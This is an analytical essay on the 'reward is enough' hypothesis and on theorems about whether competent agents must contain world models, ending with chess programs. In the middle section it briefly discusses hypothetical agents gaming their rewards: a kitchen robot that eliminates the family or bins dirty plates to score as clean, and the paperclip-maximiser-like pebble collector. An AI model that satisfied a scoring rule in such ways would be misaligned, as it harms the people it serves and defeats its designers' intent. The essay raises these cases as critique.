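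Silver and colleagues extend the argument to general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Legg and Hutter measure this ability across a large collection of environments. Silver and colleagues hold that one reward in one complex environment could be enough for general intelligence, because a single life contains many contexts. A fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day, and it may also face an injury, a drought or an invasive species. It needs different subgoals at different times, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, all serving the same reward.

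### How much of the argument rests on the environment

According to Silver and colleagues, a squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same abilities as one that minimised hunger. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal". They give the example of an agent that receives a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent better technology or build a corporation. The agent needs these abilities mostly because its environment contains the sea, vehicles and people, which can affect how many pebbles it gets, rather than because of the pebbles themselves.

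We can check this by keeping the reward the same and simplifying the environment. A squirrel in a cage with a lever that releases a nut at every press is still rewarded for minimising hunger, but it doesn't need to plan, bluff or remember hiding places.

Glukhov (2022) similarly compares species in *Reward is not enough*. If reproductive success is the reward, he writes, plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, yet hardly anyone would call them intelligent. Silver and colleagues could reply that a plant faces a different problem, because they count an agent's body as part of its environment and a rooted body allows few actions. But then nobody can say which abilities a reward calls for without specifying the agent's body as well as its habitat.

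The choice of reward still matters, since an agent whose reward doesn't depend on its surroundings needs few abilities, however rich those surroundings are. It also matters whether the agent can always earn more. Once a squirrel is full and its stores are safe, extra effort earns it nothing, but a pebble collector can always add another pebble. If it wanted only a bucketful, it would just need to walk along the beach. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. They note that some safety researchers prefer agents that satisfice, meaning that they aim for a good enough result instead of the largest possible one.

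### Enough reward and the most possible reward

Silver and colleagues start by observing that the natural world is so complex that animals need sophisticated abilities to succeed in it, "for example, to survive". In the next sentence they measure success by maximising reward, which is a very different standard. A squirrel that buries its nuts carelessly and forgets half of them may survive until spring without maximising reward.

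The difference is easy to state formally. Let $V^{\pi}$ be the total reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect. To say that an ability is required for a reward of at least $v$ is to say that

$$\text{every policy } \pi \text{ with } V^{\pi} \ge v \text{ has the ability.}$$

Raising $v$ can remove policies from this group but never adds any. An ability that is unnecessary at a low threshold can therefore become necessary at a higher one. Suppose a squirrel needs 100 nuts to get through the winter. It gets 120 by searching at random, 200 if it also remembers hiding places, and 230 if it bluffs thieves as well. If these are the only methods, the squirrel needs neither memory nor bluffing to survive. It needs memory to reach 150 and both to reach 220.

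Glukhov gives a real case of a low threshold. A bee trapped in a room flies towards the light and keeps hitting the window pane. This policy works poorly in rooms with windows, but some bees escape by luck. He also describes a very good result that takes little intelligence. Honeycomb is remarkably regular and efficient, yet bees build it by following a simple built-in rule and measuring distances with their bodies. So even for high rewards, we have to check whether a simple rule would be enough.

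Richard Sutton, one of the four authors, defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals and says that an agent can have this ability to various degrees (*What is AI?*, a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, AIhub, 2021). This suggests a more modest hypothesis, that in a rich environment earning more reward generally takes more ability. The hypothesis is plausible, especially where rivals also improve, since a method that found enough food last year may not find enough this year. But it doesn't imply that every animal that survives must have all the abilities on the list.

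### Is a squirrel generally capable?

A squirrel has several abilities, but they all serve one way of life. It can cope with a tree it has never climbed, which is a new example of a familiar kind of thing. The example gives no evidence that it could apply its memory for hiding places or its skill at bluffing to unrelated kinds of problem. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, argues that generality depends on how many *types* of problem an agent can solve. In his view, a general agent must also work out its own way of representing a new type of problem.

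Silver and colleagues give a more detailed argument that complex environments call for flexibility. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, might hunt or farm, and might face locusts or war, or go blind or deaf. Just thirty such yes-or-no circumstances allow $2^{30}$, or about a billion, combinations, and no agent could store a separate plan for each. An agent's memory is too limited to hold the knowledge that every possible life would require, so it has to learn what its own life requires as it goes along.

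This is a good argument for learning, but only a partial one for general capability. If the best response to each circumstance didn't depend on the others, thirty small rules would cover all billion combinations. An agent needs something more flexible when circumstances interact, for example when a drought makes a rival's territory worth fighting for but an injury makes fighting unwise. How often such interactions matter varies between environments. Silver and colleagues support their hypothesis with examples rather than a proof like the one Richens and colleagues offer for their claim about world models.

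The best policy also depends on the agent's limits. Silver and colleagues define an agent as having limited capacity, such as a limited number of neurons, and as having to act in real time. The best policy for a brain the size of a squirrel's may be that of an excellent squirrel, but without that limit the best policy would be very different. While discussing another question, they remark that a large collection of data on squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent that could build one would gather far more than any squirrel, so we can learn little from real squirrels about what the largest possible harvest requires.

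The pebble collector is a better example of a goal that calls for general capability. An agent that could persuade people, invent technology and run a corporation would be generally capable by most people's standards. But the example relies on a world with people and companies, a reward with no upper limit, and an agent with enough capacity to make use of both.

### Simon's ant

Complicated behaviour can also make an agent look more capable than it is. Herbert Simon gave the classic example in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant walking home across a beach shaped by wind and waves follows an irregular path, climbing a steep slope at an angle and going round a pebble. Someone who saw only a sketch of the path might take it for an expert skier's track or a student's search for a proof. Simon says that the complexity is in the surface of the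 beach, not in the ant. A machine with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going round obstacles, might follow much the same path, and on a flat beach it would presumably go straight home.

The same could be true of some of the squirrel's abilities. A squirrel that always buried nuts beside tree trunks, and always dug there, would find many of them under snow without remembering any hiding place, though someone watching might suppose that it remembered each one. Glukhov mentions simulated markets in which traders with no intelligence produce believable overall behaviour, mostly because of the market's rules.

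Simon presents his view of the ant as an empirical hypothesis, which a researcher could test by seeing whether a few simple properties account for what the ant does. A test of the squirrel would also have to compare how much food the simple forager and the squirrel collect, because the claim is that earning the reward requires many abilities. A program that moved like a squirrel but collected too little food to survive would not refute that claim.

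Simplicity can also slow the ant down, because it deals with each obstacle as it comes and is easily trapped in long detours. On a beach full of dead ends, an ant that could look further ahead would get home sooner. A complex environment can produce complicated behaviour in a simple agent while also favouring a more capable one. Whether a high reward requires the more capable agent depends on how often the simple rules fail and how much each failure reduces the reward.

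Simon also considers people quite simple as behaving systems, but he counts the information stored in a person's memory as part of the environment to which that person adapts. Silver and colleagues count knowledge as part of the agent. Simon would therefore describe a chemist as a simple system with a rich environment, while they would describe the chemist as a knowledgeable agent. Either way, the chemist must have learned some chemistry, so Simon's view of people is compatible with the claim that some goals require a great deal of knowledge.

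### Objections to the requirement claim

Roitblat considers the hypothesis circular. As he reads it, it defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the explanation given by the degree candidate in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property. He also complains that the hypothesis explains everything after the fact, because once we know what an animal does, we can always think of a reward the behaviour might have served. Voltaire's Dr Pangloss reasoned this way when he said that noses were formed to carry spectacles.

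Sutton accepts part of this. He told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He also says that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". On this reading, the hypothesis states what an intelligent agent has to do, and Roitblat is right that stating a problem does not by itself predict much. But claims about particular abilities are not circular. One such claim is that a squirrel in this wood cannot collect 200 nuts without remembering where it put them, and a forager that did so without any memory would refute it. The squirrel and kitchen robot examples suggest many such claims, though Silver and colleagues don't test them.

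Glukhov, an AI researcher at JPMorgan Chase, disputes the kitchen robot example. He argues that a robot that maximised cleanliness might get rid of everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. It would then not need to recognise dirty forks or reason with toddlers. Silver and colleagues could answer that the family would resist, so the robot would need even more ability to overcome them. In their example, the robot's work is also "judged by occasional human inspection", and an inspector would presumably notice that the family was gone.

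A milder version of Glukhov's example is harder to answer. A robot that threw every dirty plate in the bin, or locked the kitchen door, might keep the room spotless with very little perception and no social skill. Whether this would earn a high reward depends on whether the inspector cares about plates and access to the kitchen. A high reward therefore requires only the abilities needed for the least demanding strategy that satisfies the scoring rule. Someone who lists the abilities a goal seems to need may be listing what people would need to reach it in a way they find acceptable.

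Vamplew and colleagues object that a single number cannot stand for several competing aims. Suppose a squirrel can spend the day in one of three ways, which score as follows on food and safety:

| Day | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding in the open | 10 | 0 |
| Hiding | 0 | 10 |
| Feeding near cover | 4 | 4 |

If the reward gives food a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and safety a weight $1-w$, the three days earn $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. Whatever the weight, one of the first two days earns at least 5, so the squirrel will never choose the third. But if it needs at least 3 of each to survive, it can survive only the third day.

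A reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If it equals whichever of the two scores is lower, the three days earn 0, 0 and 4, and the squirrel makes the right choice. Strict priorities are harder to express as a reward. Suppose safety must always come first and food only breaks ties. If food runs from 0 to 99 in whole units, a reward of 100 points per unit of safety plus one per unit of food ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain. But a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a unit of safety lowers the average reward by only 0.1 points, so the agent would accept that risk for a single unit of food. A larger weight on safety would shrink the risks it accepts but not eliminate them.

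Sutton doubts that people have such incomparable aims. Someone may want both an expensive car and a nice place to live, but in his view these are parts of one overall goal, and people are good at trading them off. He calls the single number his "null hypothesis" and will keep it for as long as he can. Vamplew and colleagues answer that human moral and life goals cannot all be reduced to one another. The dispute is about whether a single reward can describe the goals of people and animals, so it doesn't affect the requirement claim for goals that are already a single number, such as profit.

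They also argue that an agent that has seen only one reward has no basis for adapting if the reward changes, whereas an agent that keeps track of food, safety and company separately can adjust almost at once when their relative importance shifts. The pebble collector might collect pebbles superbly in all sorts of circumstances and still need to learn a great deal before it could run a school. The other side would reply that much of what it knew about people and tools would still be useful. How much would depend on how the agent stored that knowledge, and we can't tell that from its success with pebbles alone.

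### Objections to the training claim

Even if a goal requires an ability, trial and error may fail to produce it. Roitblat argues that reward can select among the actions an agent already produces but cannot create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. Small actions can combine into new behaviour, as letters combine into new sentences, but a useful combination has to occur before reward can reinforce it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guarantee about how quickly their agents would learn and that learning would fail in some artificial environments.

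Glukhov raises a different difficulty with his kitchen robot. He says it is absurd to expect a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. Its designers have to supply such constraints from outside, and may need to add new ones whenever a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. Silver and Sutton have since suggested, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, that user feedback could refine an agent's reward function. Feedback might help with smaller mistakes, but it would come too late for an irreversible one. The robot would also be learning partly from human judgement, not from the original simple reward alone.

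Steven Byrnes, in a critique also titled *Reward Is Not Enough*, describes a problem that arises even when designers know exactly what behaviour they want. A young songbird has to learn to sing well and decide how much time to spend practising. To improve the song, its brain should receive more reward when the song sounds better. But the worse the bird sings, the more it needs to practise, so practice should be more rewarding when the song sounds bad. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, because a bird that improved slowly would find practice unrewarding just when it needed a lot of it. Byrnes says real birds solve the problem by sending different signals to the parts of the brain that control the song and the parts that decide when to practise.

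Training on a single reward can also make an agent's perception less accurate. Byrnes imagines a man, Ned, whose whole brain adjusts after every bad experience to make that experience less likely. While camping, Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is sensible. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Byrnes concludes that perception needs a training signal that rewards accuracy, whether or not what is perceived is pleasant.

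These examples count against the idea that one reward signal could train every part of an agent. They don't count against the claim that earning the reward requires many abilities, since Ned would be safer if he could recognise spiders and the bird still has to sing. Byrnes accepts that natural selection produced perception and language, and thinks the hypothesis is trivially true if that is all it means. He thinks it is mostly false as an account of how animals learn during their lives.

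Silver and colleagues allow a learning agent to use other signals, such as predictions of what it will observe next, and they note that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal its designer intended. Byrnes anticipates the reply that an agent with several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. He says he wouldn't object to that view, but it isn't the impression he got from the paper. On that view, a single reward might still be enough to judge the whole agent's performance, but its designers would have to find other signals to train some of its parts.

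## How much must an agent know about the world to reach a single goal?

"Reward is enough" argues from examples that earning a reward takes many abilities. Researchers at Google DeepMind published theorems in 2024 and 2025 about one part of ability, knowledge of how the environment works. Both theorems establish, roughly, that if an agent does well across a wide enough range of tests, someone who could observe all its choices could reconstruct a model of its environment from them. The 2024 theorem varies the conditions while keeping the goal fixed, and the 2025 theorem varies the goal while keeping the environment fixed. Neither covers a single goal in a single fixed environment, where an agent can sometimes succeed while knowing very little.

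### One goal under many conditions

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The scoring rule stays the same, but somebody may change the environment by holding a variable at a fixed value, shifting it by a constant amount or turning a yes into a no, either always or with some probability. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the average score it loses compared with the best possible policy.

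According to the theorem, an agent whose regret stays small under every such change must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever affects its score. A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities. The agent's choices determine the model exactly if the regret is zero. When the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the diagram may omit the weakest influences.

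A simple case shows how choices can reveal a probability. A woman decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it earns her one point if it rains and costs her one point if it doesn't, and leaving it at home scores zero, so she should carry it whenever rain is more likely than not. Suppose that with probability $q$ a plane will seed the clouds and make rain certain, and that otherwise the weather takes its usual course, with a chance of rain $p$. The overall chance of rain is then $q + (1-q)p$. If she starts carrying the umbrella when $q$ passes 3/8, and her choices are the best possible, $p$ must be 1/5, because

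$$\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{5}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Nobody has asked her for a forecast, but her behaviour contains one.

Her choices can also reveal her beliefs about cause and effect. A falling barometer usually comes before rain, so it is normally a good reason to take the umbrella, but not if a child has pushed the needle down. To decide well in both cases, she has to know that the weather moves the needle and not the reverse. A long record of needle positions and rainfall could fit either direction. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers, so to assess these patients well straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases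 produce the symptoms.

The agent's model has to include only the variables that affect its score, and it can leave out a few of those too. For instance, a variable that made the score more erratic without changing its average would not change the best policy. Such cases require the variable's effects on the score to balance exactly, which is why Richens and Everitt can state their result for "almost all" environments.

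Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to find a good policy for any other score that depends on the same variables. So doing well at one goal, under enough different conditions, requires knowledge that would serve many goals. This is the nearest thing to a proof of what Silver and colleagues argued, but its requirements are very demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including those it can't see, and Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to cope with fewer changes would need a less complete model. They add that the theorem doesn't imply that an agent trained on a simple reward will learn a causal model. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, the agent can't learn which is right.

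The theorem also requires that the agent's decision not alter anything else in the environment that affects its score, though the decision may affect the score directly. This excludes most of the tasks discussed so far. The umbrella decision qualifies because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Running a shop is excluded because today's order changes tomorrow's stock, and a discount changes what customers will ask for next time. Chess is also excluded, as is any other task in which actions change the state and the state affects the reward. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the result to such tasks, since they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

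### Many goals in one environment

The 2025 theorem does allow actions to change the world. Richens and colleagues keep the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and vary only the agent's goal. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. A robot that must clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3.

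The failure rate $d$ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-d$ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $d = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. From the agent's choices alone, a researcher can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ whose error satisfies

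$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}$$

The table works this out for a few cases.

| True probability $P$ | Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $d$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 1001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Because of the square root, halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1001, its policy still determines a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.07. The error is larger relative to the probability when events are rare. In the last row it can be nearly five times the probability, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

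The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot presses a button. The robot has to press the button ten times, and its first action commits it to aiming for either at most $r$ openings or more than $r$. When $r$ is 2, the door will open more than twice with probability 0.62, so the best robot bets on more than $r$. When $r$ is 3, the door will open at most three times with probability 0.65, so the best robot bets on at most $r$. A researcher who raises $r$ one step at a time and sees the bet change at 3 can infer that the door opens about three times in ten.

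More presses give a finer estimate, but near the point of change the two bets are almost equally good, so a robot with a failure rate above zero may switch bets a little early or late. This is why the bound depends on $d$. The researcher recovers the whole transition rule by repeating the procedure for every action and every pair of states.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour and made them more competent by lengthening the records. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on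 competence at every goal, at least in a very small world.

The bound is undefined at $n = 1$ because it involves dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no better method could give a useful bound for immediate goals, which the agent has to achieve with its next step. An agent can be perfect at all of these while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For example, it may need to know which of two buttons is more likely to open a door, but it would press the same one whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

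Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. If nothing interferes with the barometer or the weather, an agent can pursue many goals by predicting that the two will change together. It doesn't have to know which one causes the other to change.

The "general" agents in the title of their paper are general in the sense that they handle many goals, all within one environment, which may have only 20 states. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate the environments that software agents work in, cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is a fair summary if "general-purpose" means that the agent already handles many goals. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent with a single goal needs such a model.

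### One goal in one fixed environment

An agent can need very little knowledge of the world to reach a single goal, as a small example shows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a world of five positions in a line, numbered from −2 to 2. The agent can step left, which works with probability $p_L$, or right, which works with probability $p_R$. When a step fails, the agent stays where it is. A successful step outwards from either end takes it to the middle.

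Suppose the agent's only goal is to reach the middle eventually. If it always steps towards the middle, it is certain to get there, provided that neither probability is zero. If steps work only one time in a hundred, it will need about a hundred attempts for each, but the chance of failing $k$ times in a row is $0.99^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The same policy succeeds whether steps nearly always work or nearly always fail, so the agent does not need to know those chances, and we cannot infer them from its policy.

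The agent doesn't even need to know where the middle is. If it chose every step by tossing a coin, it would still eventually reach it, because the line is short and the goal has no deadline.

Whether the agent that heads for the middle has a world model depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term for any learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. If the agent had learned which way the middle lies, that knowledge might count as a world model. Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an approximation to the transition probabilities, and the agent does not have one in that sense.

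Cifuentes then gives a goal for which the probabilities do matter. The agent must go to either end of the line and reach the middle on the next step. It will get to an end sooner or later, but it has only one attempt at the final step. That attempt succeeds with probability $p_L$ if the agent keeps moving left and $p_R$ if it keeps moving right. The best agent therefore moves in whichever direction has the higher probability of success.

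A deadline can have a similar effect. An agent at position 2 with two steps left can start inwards or try the outward shortcut. If $p_L = 0.9$ and $p_R = 0.5$, starting inwards gives it a 0.86 chance of reaching the middle in time, against 0.75 for trying the shortcut twice. If $p_R$ rises to 0.8, the shortcut is better, at 0.96 against 0.89. To choose well, the agent needs only a rough comparison of how reliable its steps are.

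An observer who watched the agent choose in either case would learn only which option had the better odds. To work out an actual probability, the observer would have to watch the agent compare the same chance with many different alternatives. In the 2025 theorem, these comparisons come from giving the agent many goals.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see where they are

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes removes both assumptions. If an agent may choose at random, the failure rate it is allowed has to be below one half. Otherwise it could choose a side of each bet by tossing a coin, which would win half the time on average and reveal nothing about what it knows.

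Below that limit, the researcher can find the point where the agent starts to favour the other side, but the estimate is less precise. For an even chance, goals of depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never randomises. An agent that randomises can get by with somewhat less knowledge, but it still needs some to succeed often enough at deep enough goals.

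Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.2, and the agent can bet either that the next press will open it or that the next $k$ presses will all fail. The best agent bets on the failures when $k$ is seven, because seven failures in a row have probability 0.21, but bets on the single success when $k$ is eight, because eight failures have probability 0.17. These two choices show that the true probability is between 0.188 and 0.204. As the runs get longer, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

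More surprisingly, the result extends to agents that can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes explains that, after its first action, such an agent can complete the bets in the proof by moving at random until it reaches the right place. The only skill it needs is choosing the better bet at the start, which requires knowing the odds.

This depends on how we state the goals. Here they refer to the real state of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If a goal referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the transition probabilities. The difference matters for a goal such as profit, since a shop agent can see its balance but not most of what affects it. Cifuentes also points out that the goals don't penalize delay, and that the result might not hold if they did.

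### Ashby's law and the good regulator

Attempts to prove what a single goal requires go back to cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its leading figures, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, stated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956, according to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a web page on his work). The law sets a minimum for the number of different responses needed by a regulator, which is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, such as a thermostat.

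Suppose twelve kinds of disturbance can strike a system, and if the regulator always made the same response, each disturbance would lead to a different result. A regulator with three responses can't narrow the results to fewer than four, because at most three disturbances can lead to the same result, one for each response. To get the same result every time, the regulator needs twelve responses. In general, $N$ disturbances and $K$ responses leave at least $N/K$ results.

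The law applies to one goal in one environment, and the number of responses it requires depends on the environment. The goal "keep the result the same" is equally short whether there are two disturbances or two thousand. But the supposition that each disturbance needs its own response doesn't always hold. A roof, for example, handles rain, snow and hail with a single response. A regulator could also satisfy the law without any information about why its responses work, for example by using a list of twelve disturbances with the right response to each.

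*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) made the much stronger claim that anyone who wants to control a complex system must build a model of it. Conant and Ashby thought this also applied to the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival. They measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is low when the outcomes are predictable and zero when the outcome is always the same. This standard is odd if taken literally, because a heating system that kept a house at exactly freezing point would be a perfect regulator.

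Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators makes one definite response to each event in the system. If a regulator responds to the same event in different ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by choosing the more common one more often, so it isn't among the best. If the different responses all lead to the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore follows a rule that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call any regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system. They acknowledge that other regulators might do equally well without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

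But a rule of this kind may contain no information about the system because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it may assign the same response to every event. If shutting a valve is always best, then "always shut the valve" counts as a model of the whole plant. Richens and colleagues don't accept a fixed rule of behaviour as meaningful evidence that an agent has a model of its environment. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) objects that the theorem's premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

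*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the slogan but changes what it means to have a model. It defines a good regulator as an agent that, from some starting point, keeps itself and its environment within a set of good states for ever. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the states the environment might be in and treat this list as the agent's belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that, for any good regulator, the observer can choose the lists so that they change consistently as the agent acts and receives new information. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, though the model is partly the observer's way of describing the agent.

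The theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that the observer assigns to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. At the other extreme, they imagine a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects one by one. The observer's lists would then follow what the detective actually knows about the case. Both reach their goals, so success alone doesn't show how much an agent knows. That depends on how far the task requires the agent to respond to what it finds out.

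### When one reward contains many tasks

The five-state line refutes the requirement claim if the claim is meant to cover every goal. The claim is more plausible when a single reward depends on many different tasks. Suppose a robot earns a pound for each job it completes. Each job is one of a hundred bets about the button and the door, and the bets appear on a screen equally often and in random order. The robot has one simple goal, to earn money, in one fixed environment, but it must choose well on nearly all of the bets to earn close to the maximum.

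Suppose that one job doesn't affect the next, and that the robot's average success rate over the hundred jobs is within 0.1 percentage points of the best achievable. Its total shortfall is then at most 10 points, so it can't fall more than 10 points short on any one job. The better side of a bet always has at least an even chance, so this corresponds to a failure rate of at most 0.2 on each job. The reasoning about many goals then applies, and we can work out from the robot's choices how often the door opens. If we asked it only to come within one percentage point of the best average, it could fail one job completely.

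A shop may be like this robot's screen, since customers and suppliers keep presenting different problems and the owner's income depends on solving most of them. It is therefore reasonable to expect that earning close to the maximum profit would take a good deal of knowledge. The theorems don't prove this, because both start from a fixed list of variables or states, and the 2025 theorem also assumes that the rules never change, whereas a shop owner keeps meeting things that nobody listed. An owner who only has to stay in business might also ignore most of the problems, as the robot could ignore some of its jobs.

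General capability also takes more than knowledge of one environment. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, but they don't prove that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that has the information may also be unable to use it well. The rules of chess describe exactly how every move changes the board, but most people who know the rules play badly.

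## What have game-playing programs shown about simple goals?

We can define winning in one line, whether the game is noughts and crosses or Go. Games therefore let us keep the goal simple while the environment grows from a few squares to an unbounded world. Researchers also wrote down long in advance what they thought a machine would need to win, so we can compare their forecasts with the results.

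### What people expected of chess

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell separately predicted that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years, by 1968, according to the annotated reading list *Philosophy of Computer Science*. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 29 years after that deadline, but its success explained very little about how people think when they are not playing chess.

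Douglas Hofstadter made a different forecast in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He predicted that any programs that could beat everyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", and "just as temperamental as people". Such a program, if offered a game, might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed this forecast in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Kasparov had won his first match against Deep Blue in 1996. By then the program could beat almost anyone else, and Davis considered the forecast thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could only produce an extremely good next move. It couldn't talk about poetry, and it contained surprisingly little knowledge of chess. It couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is.

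Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where Deep Blue was weak and steering towards those weaknesses. Davis expected that a later program might overcome this advantage in chess, as Deep Blue did the following year. But he thought a reasoner who can abstract in this way would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't.

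Deep Blue found good chess moves by searching through enormous numbers of continuations, so playing chess well doesn't require the general abilities that people use to play it. Hofstadter's forecast seems natural if we start from human players, who have no separate mental faculty for chess and rely on the same memory, imagination and planning they use in the rest of life.

### How AlphaZero learns from the result of a game

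Deep Blue's success could be attributed to the general intelligence of the people who built it, since grandmasters helped choose the features by which programs like it judged a position, and engineers tuned the weight of each one. DeepMind, however, gave AlphaZero the rules of the game but no advice on how to play well (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

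AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position $s$ and outputs a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, which indicates how promising each move looks, and a number $v$, which estimates how the game will end. Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program then plays against itself. Before each move it simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. It records the share of simulations that began with each move as a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

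Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network's prediction is far from the result. If the program reaches similar positions in 100 games, winning 60 and losing 40, the average result is 0.2, and a prediction of 0.2 gives the smallest total squared error. Over many games, the network can therefore learn to rate an early position as slightly favourable, even though the reward arrives only at the end.

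The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave a knight move a 40% probability but the search spent 70% of its simulations on it, training moves that probability towards 70%. The next search then starts from better guesses and can find even better moves. The last term discourages very large parameters.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In that time, 5,000 specialised chips generated games and another 64 trained the network. The full training run used nearly three billion positions, counting repeats. The fully trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

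AlphaZero also discovered on its own the twelve openings that people play most often. Its reward contained no information about openings, so this is a small example of a learner picking up useful skills that nobody rewarded directly, as *Reward is enough* describes. But all of these skills concern chess. Unlike a chess agent with access to a whole computer, AlphaZero could only move pieces, and nothing outside the board affected its reward.

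### One training method and three separate players

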